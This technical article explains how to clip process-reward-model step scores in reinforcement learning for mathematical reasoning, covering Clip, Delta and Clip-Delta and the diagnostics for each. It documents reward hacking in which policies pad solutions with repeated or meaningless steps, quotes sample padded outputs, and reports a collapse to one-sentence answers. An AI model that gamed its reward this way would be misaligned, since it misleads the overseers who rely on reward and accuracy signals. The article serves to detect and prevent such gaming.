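# Clipping process-reward-model step scores to zero or below in reinforcement learning for reasoning

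## Process reward models and how their scores enter training

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a language model writes many solutions to a problem, and an algorithm makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. A process reward model (PRM) is a separate model that scores each step of a solution, usually between 0 and 1, by how likely the solution so far is to be sound. Using the sum of these scores as a reward gives the model in training feedback on every step instead of only at the end, but it also lets the model increase its reward by writing more steps. To fix this, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, proposed clipping the scores by subtracting a threshold from each one and capping the result at zero. Steps that score at or above the threshold then add nothing to the reward, while lower-scoring steps reduce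 it. They worked on mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer against a known one.

### Steps, prefixes and scores

A language model writes its solution as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but PRMs score whole reasoning steps. A step is the text between two agreed markers. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained their model to start each step on a new line, while Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, split solutions at blank lines. Because the model being trained produces these line breaks, the same argument can be written as four steps or as twelve.

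The solution prefix at step k consists of steps 1 through k. A PRM takes the question and a prefix and returns one number, so the score people attach to step 4 is a score for steps 1 through 4 together.

An outcome reward model (ORM) estimates whether a solution's final answer is right. Both an ORM and a PRM can produce a score at any point in the text, but an ORM is trained on the correctness of final answers, while a PRM is trained on labels for individual steps. An ORM adds little if the training program can already check the answer. Gao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on questions from the MathInstruct dataset and tested it on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The model reached 30.58% accuracy with answer checking alone and 30.57% with an ORM added.

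PRMs first proved useful for choosing among finished solutions, not for training. Lightman and colleagues sampled many solutions per problem, multiplied the step scores within each, and kept the solution with the highest product. This method solved 78.2% of the problems in a MATH test subset. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used the lowest step score instead. With scores between 0 and 1, adding a step to the end of a solution can't raise either the product or the minimum. But reinforcement learning sums rewards, so an extra step can raise the total. Clipping step scores to zero or below addresses this problem.

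### Where the step labels come from

Lightman and colleagues paid people to read solutions and mark each step positive, negative or neutral, with neutral covering steps that were subtly misleading, or valid but unhelpful. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels across 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They supervised the PRM only up to the first wrong step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) does the same, arguing that a step's correctness becomes ambiguous after an earlier error. Human labels are expensive and contain many errors. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) reports that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong.

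Wang and colleagues estimate the quality of a step without annotators. They define quality as the step's potential to lead to the correct answer.

1. Cut the solution off after the step in question.
2. Have a language model, the "completer", finish the solution N times from that prefix.
3. Check the N final answers against the known one.
4. Record either a soft label, the fraction of completions that came out right, or a hard label, which is 1 if at least one came out right and 0 otherwise.

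Gao and colleagues used the hard version, with Qwen2-7B-Instruct as the completer and 8 completions per step. This test is lenient because a step is labeled "correct" if any one of the 8 completions succeeds. If the completer has a 10% chance of reaching the right answer from some prefix, the chance of at least one success in 8 tries is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. At a 25% chance of success, the figure is 90%. The score of a PRM trained on such labels therefore roughly reflects whether the problem is still solvable from that point. This differs from whether the step is right or whether it helped, since a step that adds nothing leaves the problem as solvable as it was.

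Zhang and colleagues draw the same distinction when they say that completion labels turn a PRM into something like a value model, which forecasts eventual success. To measure the effect, they trained one PRM on 860,000 solutions with completion labels, another on the same solutions with labels from a large language model acting as judge, and a third on about 264,000 human-labelled samples from PRM800K. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution, the PRM trained on completion labels averaged 40.1 out of 100, the one trained on the judge's labels 46.5 and the one trained on human labels 56.5. The order reversed when the PRMs picked the best of 8 finished solutions, with scores of 65.9%, 65.3% and 64.9%. These differences are small, though, and a plain majority vote among the 8 answers scored higher than all three PRMs, at 66.2%.

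The ProcessBench result is the one that matters for clipping, because clipping leaves only penalties for poor steps. Those penalties depend on the PRM giving poor steps low scores, which is what PRMs trained on completion labels do worst.

One problem is that the labels depend on the completer. An imperfect completer can fail from a correct prefix, which lowers the label (*SCAN*, 2025). Labels can also be too high. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) attributes some overestimated labels to reflection, in which the completions revisit earlier work. A completer that repairs a mistake will make the mistaken step look correct, so using a stronger completer doesn't fully solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues got better results by keeping only the solutions on which the completions and the judge agreed about where the error was. This filter removed about 60%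 of the data, and the resulting PRM found errors about as well as the one trained on the judge's labels for the full set. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), still reports that automatic labels can be worse than human and judge labels and that consensus filtering helps.

### The training objective

The policy is the language model in training, seen as a set of probabilities for what to write next. For each question q the policy writes a solution s of K steps, and training adjusts the policy to maximise the average, over questions and solutions, of

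α · (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K) + success reward − β · log( π(s | q) / π₀(s | q) )

Here r₁ to r_K are the process rewards, one at the end of each step, and the coefficient α sets their weight. In the plain version, each r is the PRM's score for that step. Clipping changes only the r terms in the objective.

The success reward is 1 if the final answer matches the known answer and 0 if it does not. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the same scheme, with a program that compares the answers and assigns the reward. This reward is hard to exploit, but it is sparse. A solution that may run to hundreds of tokens receives only one number, which does not show where a wrong solution failed. Process rewards are meant to fill this gap.

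The last term penalizes the policy for drifting from a reference model, π₀, which is usually the model before this training. It compares the probability of the solution under the current policy, π, with its probability under π₀. The logarithm of that ratio, averaged over many solutions, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

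Gao and colleagues used a weight of 1 for the process rewards, 5 for the success reward and 0.1 for the KL penalty in their experiments. These weights correspond to α = 0.2 and β = 0.02 in the formula above, where the success reward has weight 1. With raw step scores, they favour correctness less than they appear to. Ten steps that score 0.9 each add 9 points whether or not the final answer is right, while a correct answer adds 5.

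Earlier results still gave good reason to try process rewards. Wang and colleagues had trained Mistral-7B with a reward at the end of each step, raising its accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Training the same model with an outcome reward model's reward raised its accuracy to 81.8% and 31.3%. However, Wang and colleagues capped sequences at 512 tokens, which may have left little room for superfluous steps.

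Any such objective can lead to reward hacking, in which the policy produces outputs that earn a high reward without achieving what the reward was supposed to measure. This requires no intent from the model, because training reinforces whatever earned reward. A learned reward model such as a PRM is only an approximation, and optimisation tends to exploit its mistakes. The KL penalty partly guards against this by discouraging outputs that were very unlikely under the reference model. The success reward is harder to hack than a PRM because a program computes it by checking the model's answer against a fixed one.

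### Returns, advantages and the two common algorithms

The return at a given step of a solution is the sum of all rewards from that step to the end. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) uses the common form, in which later rewards count for progressively less, but Gao and colleagues use a plain sum when they analyse returns. The return credited to step 3 therefore includes its own process reward, those of all later steps, and the success reward.

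Returns alone are a noisy measure of how good a token is, because nearly every response to an easy question gets a high return. Training algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected return at that point. The difference is called the advantage. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

A reward of zero can therefore still affect training. If the expected return at some point is −0.3 and the actual return is 0, the advantage is +0.3, and training reinforces the step even though nothing in the solution earned a positive reward. Clipping relies on this to let training favour one step over another when no process reward is above zero.

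*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which gets its baseline from a learned value function. For language models, this is usually another network of about the same size as the policy, which predicts the return from each point in the text. PPO takes several optimisation steps on each batch of samples and limits how much the objective can gain from changing the policy. Gao and colleagues used PPO throughout.

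Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath*, removes the value function. It samples a group of solutions to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When the only reward is for success, every token in a solution gets the same advantage. For example, if four of eight solutions are right, tokens in the right ones get +1 and tokens in the wrong ones get −1.

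GRPO also has a version for process rewards. It normalises each step's reward against all the step rewards in the group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and all later steps. Combining this version with clipping is risky. If any step in the group is penalised, the average clipped reward is negative, and subtracting it turns every zero into a positive number. Each additional unpenalised step then increases the sum, which clipping was meant to prevent.

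### Other things called clipping

PPO has its own clipping, which applies to a probability ratio rather than to rewards. The ratio is a token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the sample. Once the ratio leaves the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further no longer improves the objective. Schulman and colleagues got their best results with ε = 0.2, which gave an average normalised score of 0.82 on seven simulated robotics tasks, compared with −0.39 with no limit. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) cautions that the ratio can still end up outside the range, because this clipping limits only the incentive to change it. A PPO run with clipped step scores uses both kinds of clipping, with η setting the threshold for step scores and ε setting the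 range for the probability ratio.

"Clip ratio" in a training log can mean two other things. In *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) and the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), it is the share of responses cut off at the length limit. One Skywork run started at about 40% with a limit of 8,000 tokens. The training library Swift logs this share as `completions/clipped_ratio`. In another library, twinkle-kit, `train/clip_ratio` is the fraction of tokens to which PPO-style clipping applied. Anyone watching for solutions that grow too long needs the share of truncated responses, so it helps to check which figure the library reports.

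Reward clipping also has an older sense, from game-playing agents. Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to 1 and every negative one to −1, because scores in Atari games differ widely in scale and they wanted to use one learning rate for all of them. A later version of the agent cut rewards off at −1 and 1. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) notes that the agent therefore cannot distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000. Clipping step scores has a similar effect on one side only, since all steps at or above the threshold get the same score while steps below it keep their differences. A cap at zero also removes positive rewards altogether, whereas the Atari agents could still earn them, and earn more by playing on.

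## How to tell that a model is padding its solutions for step scores

Gao and colleagues found the problem when they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose language model, with the success reward plus the raw score of every step. Their PRM started from the same model. They compared the results with runs that used answer checking alone and runs that added an outcome reward model to it.

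Solution length and step count changed similarly in the two comparison runs. With raw step scores, length and step count rose steeply while accuracy on MATH fell from 24.90% before training to 11.16% after one epoch. Accuracy was lower still in later epochs.

The model was padding its solutions with repeated, trivial or meaningless steps that did not help solve the problem. One solution, to a question about the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, begins with the steps "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers", "Establish formula", "Plug numbers into formula" and "Solve", which the PRM scored from 0.98 down to 0.93. These steps contain no errors, but as printed they contain no arithmetic either. Later steps include an emoji (0.20), "Step ready." (0.12) and "Step nothing." (0.13). The return for the whole solution was 146.42.

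A return of 146.42 requires at least 142 steps, because a step can score at most 1 and a correct answer added 5 in this experiment. If most steps scored around 0.15, it would take more than 900. An ordinary ten-step solution that scores 0.9 on each step and reaches the correct answer earns 14.

### Why extra steps pay

The return is a sum, so any step with a score above zero raises it. *Stop Summation* names this summing as the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs and proposes crediting a step with the lowest of the future rewards instead of their sum.

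How quickly padding raises the reward depends on what the extra steps contain. A repeated correct step scores about as high as the original, perhaps 0.9, so six repeats add more reward than a correct answer did under the weights that Gao and colleagues used. A meaningless step such as "Step ready." scores far lower, and at 0.15 each, it takes 34 of them to add as much reward as a correct answer. But meaningless steps are short and easy to produce, and nothing in the reward limits their number.

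The KL penalty does little to stop a model from padding its solutions with repeated lines. Once a line has appeared several times, a language model usually gives a high probability to repeating it. The reference model does this too, so the penalty stays small.

Accuracy falls when a model pads its solutions, even though a padded solution can still be correct. There are probably two reasons. When padding makes the scores of solutions to the same question differ by a hundred points, the 5 points for a correct answer hardly affect which solutions training reinforces. Also, a solution that reaches the length limit may never state an answer.

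PRMs do not seem to reward wordiness within a step. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) used a language model to lengthen the wording of existing solutions without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell by only 0.01 with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and 0.03 with Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, both 7-billion-parameter models. This suggests that summed scores favour longer solutions mainly because those solutions have more steps.

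### Why the PRM scores repeats highly

Completion labels measure whether the problem is still solvable, and repeating a correct step does not change that. A PRM that learned these labels perfectly would therefore score the repeated step about as high as the original.

A step's score describes the state of the solution, but its reward should reflect what the step contributed. *Rewarding Progress* argues in general terms that the reward should measure the change in the likelihood of success. By that standard, a repeated step should get almost no reward.

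Human labels can have a similar gap. PRM800K has a neutral label for steps that are valid but unhelpful, and someone training a PRM on it has to decide whether that label counts as good. If it does, the PRM again learns to give good scores to steps that add nothing.

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested whether PRMs notice superfluous steps. It used GPT-4o to rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K so that they contained specific flaws. In 758 of the test cases, the flaw was redundancy, meaning steps that one could delete without affecting the solution. Fourteen open PRMs averaged 50.5 out of 100 on these cases, against 80.2 for human evaluators. On circular reasoning, where a solution loops back to an earlier step, the PRMs averaged 52.9 and the humans 81.7.

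More capable PRMs were not much better at detecting redundancy. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B had the highest overall score of the fourteen, 68.2, but scored only 50.4 on redundancy. The best redundancy score was 61.0, from ReasonEval, a 7-billion-parameter model. Switching to a stronger PRM may therefore improve error detection but barely reduce the incentive to repeat steps.

The PRM gives meaningless steps low scores, but these still add to the return because a PRM of this kind outputs a probability, which can't be negative. In the case study, such steps scored 0.12 to 0.20, which any sensible cutoff would count as bad. The policy would therefore gain reward from writing nonsense steps even if the PRM classified every one of them correctly.

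The training data may raise these low scores further. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that PRMs often give high scores to plausible but incorrect steps, and traces this partly to the labels. Even a wrong solution usually contains many correct steps before its first error, so steps labeled correct can outnumber those labeled incorrect. Steps like "Step nothing." are also unlike anything an ordinary model writes when generating solutions for PRM training, so there is little reason to trust their scores.

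PRMs differ widely in how lenient they are. In *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025), Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accurately judged 90.8% of correct steps and 42.9% of wrong steps, while Skywork-PRM-7B accurately judged 22.7% and 93.0%. A stricter PRM slows padding because each extra step gets less reward, but summed scores still reward it. How much a given PRM rewards padding is worth measuring before training.

### Three probes to run before training

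Gao and colleagues confirmed their explanation with synthetic solutions, which need only the PRM and a few finished solutions and no reinforcement learning. They started from a correct solution and padded it in three ways:

1. Append nonsense steps to the end, such as "Step done." or "Step end."
2. Repeat a step from the middle of the solution.
3. Repeat the last sentence, which states the answer.

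Their printed example is a word problem about sharing 220 baseball cards among brothers, which Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct had solved in three steps. The second probe repeats the opening of step 2, and the third repeats "The answer is: 110" several times.

They then computed the return of each padded solution and subtracted the return of the original. The final answer is the same in both, so the success reward cancels out and the difference comes from the process rewards:

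difference = α · (sum of process rewards, padded − sum of process rewards, original)

A positive difference means the padded version earns more reward. With raw step scores, both the nonsense steps and the repeated middle step produced returns far above the original solution's.

The third probe is useful for checking corrections that seem like they should work. Gao and colleagues tried dividing the process rewards by the number of steps and, separately, subtracting a penalty for each step. With either correction, a solution padded with enough repeats of its last sentence got a higher return than the original. Dividing by the number of steps turns the sum into an average, which rises whenever the added steps score above it, as a confident restatement of a correct answer easily can.

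A reasonable version of this test before training with a PRM uses a few dozen correct solutions from the policy, padded with, say, 1, 5 and 20 extra steps. The padding has to contain the step markers that the training code looks for. If the code splits solutions at blank lines and the repeated sentences have none between them, the PRM will treat them all as one step and the test will miss the problem. Printing the individual scores also helps, because extra steps that score 0.9 will distort training much sooner than ones that score 0.1, though both give a positive difference.

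The probes are also worth running on wrong solutions. If 20 extra steps raise a wrong solution's reward above a correct one's, padding outweighs correctness at the chosen weights.

A good result on all three probes is weaker evidence than a bad one, because the probes cover only padding that someone thought of in advance, while reinforcement learning searches a much larger space of possible outputs.

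### The same failure in other training runs

In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) saw padding with a larger model and a different algorithm. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 57,000 problems and split each response into steps at double line breaks. The algorithm credited each token with the sum of the rewards from that point on, minus a baseline computed from other responses to the same question. These runs had no success reward, so training could increase only the reward model's scores.

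They measured repetition with a "repeat score". It counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or punctuation marks, after removing formulas and code:

repetition-n = 1 − (number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams)

The repeat score is the larger of the values for n = 2 and n = 3. It is 0 if no pair or triple of words occurs twice and approaches 1 if the text repeats one phrase over and over.

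With both a standard PRM and a variant that learns to rank steps, the reward rose quickly, responses became very long, the repeat score came close to its maximum and accuracy fell. One response to a question about an arithmetic sequence sets up the right formulas, makes a mistake at the end and starts over. It then repeatedly writes the heading for the sum of the first nine terms and ends in fragments such as "Let9". This padding matches what Gao and colleagues found.

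Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained without a success reward to push the policy towards correct answers, so their runs can't show how much padding such a reward would have prevented. Gao and colleagues included a success reward with five times the weight of the process rewards, and their model still padded its solutions.

Splitting useful work into more steps than it needs is closely related to padding. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, call this step inflation and describe simple operations broken into many sub-steps. One reward they tried includes the fraction of steps that the PRM marks as correct. Splitting can raise a reward like that even though it doesn't sum step scores. A solution with four correct steps and one wrong one has a fraction of 0.8, and dividing the correct work into 19 steps raises it to 0.95. The probes above would not catch this directly, but one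 can add a fourth that rewrites a solution in twice as many steps with the same content.

Repetition also appears outside mathematics. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to write critiques, with a process reward for resembling human ones. Late in training, the model repeated identical critiques and its responses became excessively long. The process reward rose while the outcome reward fell.

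### Similar symptoms with a different cause

In some runs, reward rises and accuracy falls for reasons unrelated to summing step scores. Clipping step scores would not fix these runs, so it is important to distinguish them from runs where the model is padding its solutions.

*PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using another language model as a judge. The judge received the problem, a reference solution and the model's response, and gave the whole response a single score of 0, 0.5 or 1. When this score was the only reward, accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, rose to 44.0% over the first 300 training steps. Then responses grew much longer without getting better. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the judge's score approached its maximum of 1.

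Three responses per problem were sampled from the collapsed model. One problem was to find all positive integers n such that n² + 1 divides n! + 1. The model before training solved it in all three attempts, averaging 866 tokens. A model trained on checked answers also solved it every time, using 1,583 tokens. The collapsed model used 3,072 tokens and failed all three times. Each of its responses began with real work on the problem, then switched after about 1,500 to 2,000 tokens to the same unrelated exercise about perpendicular vectors, solved that exercise and gave its answer.

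The long responses are padded in the everyday sense, but the judge gave each solution a single score, so an extra step added nothing by itself. They scored higher because the judge rated tidy, irrelevant mathematics as if it were a good solution. There are no step scores to clip, so the remedy has to address the judge's errors or how training uses its scores.

Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with a PRM as the only source of reward. The PRM scored individual steps, but the reward was not the sum of those scores. In the run with Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, the reward was the score of the last step. It rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never got past 3 to 4%.

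They then tested how much of this gain came from style. On problems from the 2025 exam, the trained model's solutions had an average reward of 0.641, compared with 0.246 for the model before training. When they had the solutions rephrased with the mathematics unchanged, the average dropped to 0.472. Rephrasing therefore removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The rest of the gain isn't evidence of good reasoning, since almost all the answers were still wrong.

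The run with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B used the lowest step score as the reward, and the policy exploited it by removing steps rather than adding them. Its solutions collapsed to a single sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step. The reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to 0%.

Accuracy is a coarse measure in both runs. An AIME year has 30 problems, so 3 to 4% is about one problem, and a model this small had little accuracy to lose. The runs are good evidence that PRM reward can rise without any improvement in reasoning, but we can learn little from them about how much that reward harms a model that could already solve the problems.

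### What to log and which pattern means trouble

The total reward hides padding, because it goes up. These quantities, logged separately, make it visible:

- the number of steps per solution, counted by the same code that prepares steps for the PRM, along with the number of tokens and the share of responses cut off at the length limit;
- the process reward, both summed over each solution and averaged per step;
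- the repeat score or a similar measure of repetition;
- accuracy on problems outside the training set, checked against known answers.

When a model pads its solutions, the summed process reward and the step count rise while checked accuracy stalls or falls. The average score per step helps to distinguish meaningless padding from repeated correct steps. Suppose a solution has five steps with an average score of 0.96, and the policy adds 45 meaningless steps scored at 0.15. The sum rises from 4.8 to 11.55, but the average drops to 0.23. If the policy repeats correct steps instead, the sum also rises, but the average stays high.

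The repeat score can miss meaningless steps. If each step is "Step" followed by a different word and a full stop, only about a third of the word pairs are repeats and none of the triples are, so the score stays near 0.33 however long the solution gets. Emoji may not count at all, since Zhang, Shan and colleagues keep only letters, digits and basic punctuation. The step count is a better indicator in such cases. Ordinary mathematical writing also repeats phrases, so the repeat score is most useful when compared with the same model's score at the start of training.

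Longer solutions alone are no reason to stop a run. In the experiments of Tan and colleagues, a version that compared process scores only among correct solutions had responses grow to about 4,600 tokens each, while its accuracy on OlympiadBench rose to 52%. If there is enough computing power, a parallel run with only the success reward is a good reference for how long the solutions need to be.

| What is happening | Process reward | Length | Checked accuracy | Example |
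|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding with repeated text | Rises | Rises, with a high repeat score | Falls | Zhang, Shan and colleagues |
| Padding with meaningless steps | Sum rises, average per step falls | Step count rises | Falls | Gao and colleagues |
| Filler that misleads a judge of whole solutions | Rises to its maximum | Rises | Rises at first, then collapses | Tan and colleagues |
| Collapse to an empty answer | Jumps to its maximum | Shrinks to one sentence | Falls to zero | Tiwari and colleagues |

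The time between the first warning sign and the failure varies. In the run with the judge, length rose sharply around step 300 and accuracy crashed after step 600, which left plenty of time to intervene. The collapse to one sentence took fewer than 100 steps. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent whose process reward kept rising while its outcome reward fell after update 30. The agent kept gathering evidence with its tools and often stopped before committing to a final result. An accuracy check every few hundred updates would miss the second and third of these failures.

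Metrics can't always distinguish padded solutions from legitimately long ones, so reading some of the output also helps. The most informative solutions are those with the highest process reward and a wrong final answer. If they consist of repeated lines or one-word steps, the cause is the summing of step scores, which rewards the model for adding steps. Fluent, varied solutions indicate instead that the PRM is scoring bad reasoning too highly, and capping its scores will not help much.

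## How to compute the clipped reward, alone and with step differences

The clip stops padding from paying off by removing every positive term from the sum of process rewards. Gao and colleagues define the process reward for step k as

rₖ = min(xₖ − η, 0)

where xₖ is the step score and η is the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a step that scores 0.9 gets min(0.4, 0) = 0, and a step that scores 0.15 gets −0.35. They also proposed Delta, which uses the difference between adjacent step scores, and Clip-Delta, which applies the clip first and then takes the differences. The threshold of 0.5 is only an illustration here and in the examples below.

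### From a finished solution to advantages

1. Split the solution into steps with the same marker that the PRM saw in its own training.
2. Score each prefix. A PRM that reads from left to right can usually return all the scores in one pass.
3. Apply the formula to each score.
4. Put each process reward on the last token of its step, and give the other tokens zero.
5. Add the success reward on the last token of the whole solution.
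6. For each token, sum the rewards from there to the end and subtract a baseline.

In pseudocode, with the KL penalty left out because it stays the same:

```
steps = split(solution)
K = number of steps
for k = 1 to K:
    x[k] = PRM(question, steps 1 to k)
    r[k] = min(x[k] - eta, 0)

reward = 0 for every token
for k = 1 to K:
    reward[last token of step k] += alpha * r[k]
reward[last token of solution] += 1 if answer is correct, else 0

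for each token t:
    G[t] = sum of reward from t to the end
    advantage[t] = G[t] - V[t]      # V = predicted return
```

*DeepSeekMath* and *Stop Summation* also put process rewards on the last token of each step. With a plain sum, every token in a step then has the same return, because the sum from any of them includes the reward at the end. If the code puts the reward on the step's first token, the rest of the step gets no credit for it. Blank lines between steps can cause a similar error if the code doesn't consistently assign them to the step before or the step after.

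The last line of the pseudocode computes the simplest form of the advantage. PPO implementations usually use a smoothed version, computed from the same rewards, that relies more on the value function's predictions. *Stop Summation* doesn't use a value function. It takes each response's success reward and subtracts the average success reward of the other responses to the same prompt. It uses a separate baseline for process rewards and normalises it by the maximum generation length, because dividing by each response's own length would introduce a length bias.

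### Why the formula needs both the subtraction and the cap

Either the subtraction or the cap alone would leave a way to gain from padding.

Take a solution whose five steps score 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.93, the scores of the first five steps in the padded solution that Gao and colleagues printed. One padded version appends ten repeats of a correct step, each scoring 0.9, and another appends ten nonsense steps, each scoring 0.15. With η = 0.5, the process rewards add up as follows:

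| Process reward | Five steps | With ten repeats at 0.9 | With ten nonsense steps at 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 4.78 | 13.78 | 6.28 |
| Subtraction only: score − η | 2.28 | 6.28 | −1.22 |
| Cap only: min(score, η) | 2.5 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| Clip: min(score − η, 0) | 0 | 0 | −3.5 |

Subtraction alone gives nonsense steps a negative reward, but each repeated step still earns 0.4. A policy trained on this reward would learn to repeat its highest-scoring steps. The cap alone lowers the reward for a repeated step from 0.9 to 0.5 and doesn't change the reward for nonsense steps, which already score below the cap. Only the full formula gives no positive reward to either kind of padding.

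The clip removes the incentive to repeat correct steps but does not penalize repeating them, so the five-step solution and its fifteen-step version receive the same reward.

### What the clip bounds and what it leaves open

Each process reward is the smaller of some number and zero, so neither a single process reward nor any sum of them can be positive. A solution can therefore receive at most the success reward, which it gets in full if the answer is right and every step scores at least η.

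Appending steps can't raise the sum either. A PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so new steps at the end don't change the earlier scores, and their own clipped scores are zero or negative.

Inserting a step in the middle of a solution may change the PRM's scores for later steps, because every later prefix now contains it. Suppose a step scores 0.3 and incurs a penalty of 0.2. If an extra line of explanation before it raises its score to 0.5 or more, the penalty disappears and the sum rises by 0.2. The extra line may improve the solution, or it may just contain a phrase that raises the PRM's score. Either way, an insertion can raise the sum only by reducing penalties the solution already had, so the total can't exceed zero.

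The sum of the clipped scores has no fixed lower bound. Each step can lower it by at most η, since a step's score can't be below zero, but the formula doesn't limit the number of steps. With the weights that Gao and colleagues used, 1 for process rewards and 5 for success, fifteen nonsense steps that each score 0.15 lower the total by 5.25. A correct solution with those steps totals −0.25, which is lower than the zero earned by a wrong solution whose steps all pass the threshold. The clip therefore doesn't guarantee that correct solutions outrank wrong ones. It also favours solutions with fewer steps, because each poor step lowers the total.

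With the clipped reward, the return at each step includes the penalties for all later steps, so a poor step 8 also lowers the return of the seven steps before it. This is normal in reinforcement learning, since an early choice may have caused the later mistake, but it adds noise when the early steps had nothing to do with the mistake.

### Delta and the telescoping sum

Delta bounds the return in another way. Each step's process reward is its own score minus the score of the next step, with special cases for the last two steps of a solution with K steps:

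- for every step before step K − 1, rₖ = xₖ − xₖ₊₁;
- for step K − 1, the reward is its own score;
- for step K, the last step, the reward is 0.

Gao and colleagues leave out the last step's score because the success reward already covers that step.

Individual Delta rewards look odd, because a step gets a high reward when the next one is bad. Their sum is easier to interpret. Write m for the second-to-last step, K − 1. The process rewards from step k to the end then add up to

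(xₖ − xₖ₊₁) + (xₖ₊₁ − xₖ₊₂) + … + (xₘ₋₁ − xₘ) + xₘ = xₖ

Each score after the first appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so these scores cancel in a telescoping sum. The process return from any step except the last is that step's score, and from the last step it is zero. A whole solution with at least two steps therefore has a process return of x₁, however many steps follow. The five-step solution above and both of its padded versions have a process return of 0.98 under Delta.

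With the success reward included, the return from step k is α · xₖ, plus 1 if the answer is correct. With the weights of 1 and 5, a correct solution gets at least 5 and a wrong one at most 1. Delta therefore guarantees that any correct solution has a higher return than any wrong one, which the clip doesn't.

The cancellation depends on three details of the code:

- *No discounting.* If later rewards count for less, the plus and minus terms no longer match, and a small negative multiple of each later score remains.
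- *The right last step.* When a response hits the length limit, the code has to treat the last step actually written as step K. If it recognises the last step only by an end-of-text token, truncated responses will get the wrong sum.
- *No normalisation of individual step rewards.* GRPO's version for process rewards subtracts the group's average from each reward. Delta rewards have a positive average, because they add up to the first step's score, so this subtraction charges a solution for every additional step.

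To catch all three errors, you can compute the return at the first token of each step in a few solutions and compare it with α · xₖ plus the success reward.

### Clip-Delta

Clip-Delta applies the clip to every score and then takes differences. If cₖ = min(xₖ − η, 0) is the clipped value, the process rewards are cₖ − cₖ₊₁ for the early steps, the step's own clipped value for step K − 1, and 0 for the last step. In code, one function can compute both versions:

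```
function delta(v, K):
    for k = 1 to K:
        if k < K - 1:   r[k] = v[k] - v[k+1]
        if k == K - 1:  r[k] = v[k]
        if k == K:      r[k] = 0
    return r

# Delta:       r = delta(x, K)
# Clip-Delta:  r = delta(c, K)
```

The telescoping argument holds for any values, so it applies to cₖ as it did to xₖ. The process return from step k is cₖ, or zero for the last step. For earlier steps, it is zero if the step passes the threshold, and otherwise it is negative by the amount the step falls short. The return is always between −η and zero, so Clip-Delta has the lower bound that the clip alone lacks.

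Here are the three methods applied to a solution with one bad step, again with η = 0.5. The returns omit the success reward and the weight α.

| Step | Score | Clip reward | Clip return | Delta reward | Delta return | Clip-Delta reward | Clip-Delta return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
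| 4 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Clipping alone lowers the returns of steps 1 to 3, while Clip-Delta lowers only the return of step 3. Under Clip-Delta, step 2 gets a reward of 0.3, which cancels the penalty that follows. Positive values in a log of individual Clip-Delta rewards are therefore expected.

The drawback of Delta and Clip-Delta is that they account for a step's consequences only through the success reward and whatever the PRM can predict. If step 2 used a clumsy method that made the mistake in step 3 likely, clipping alone penalizes step 2 for that mistake, but Clip-Delta doesn't. A PRM trained on completion labels partly makes up for this because its scores already predict eventual success.

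Taking differences before clipping would penalise good work. In a ten-step solution that scores 0.9 at every step, the first eight differences are zero, and min(0 − 0.5, 0) turns each into a penalty of 0.5.

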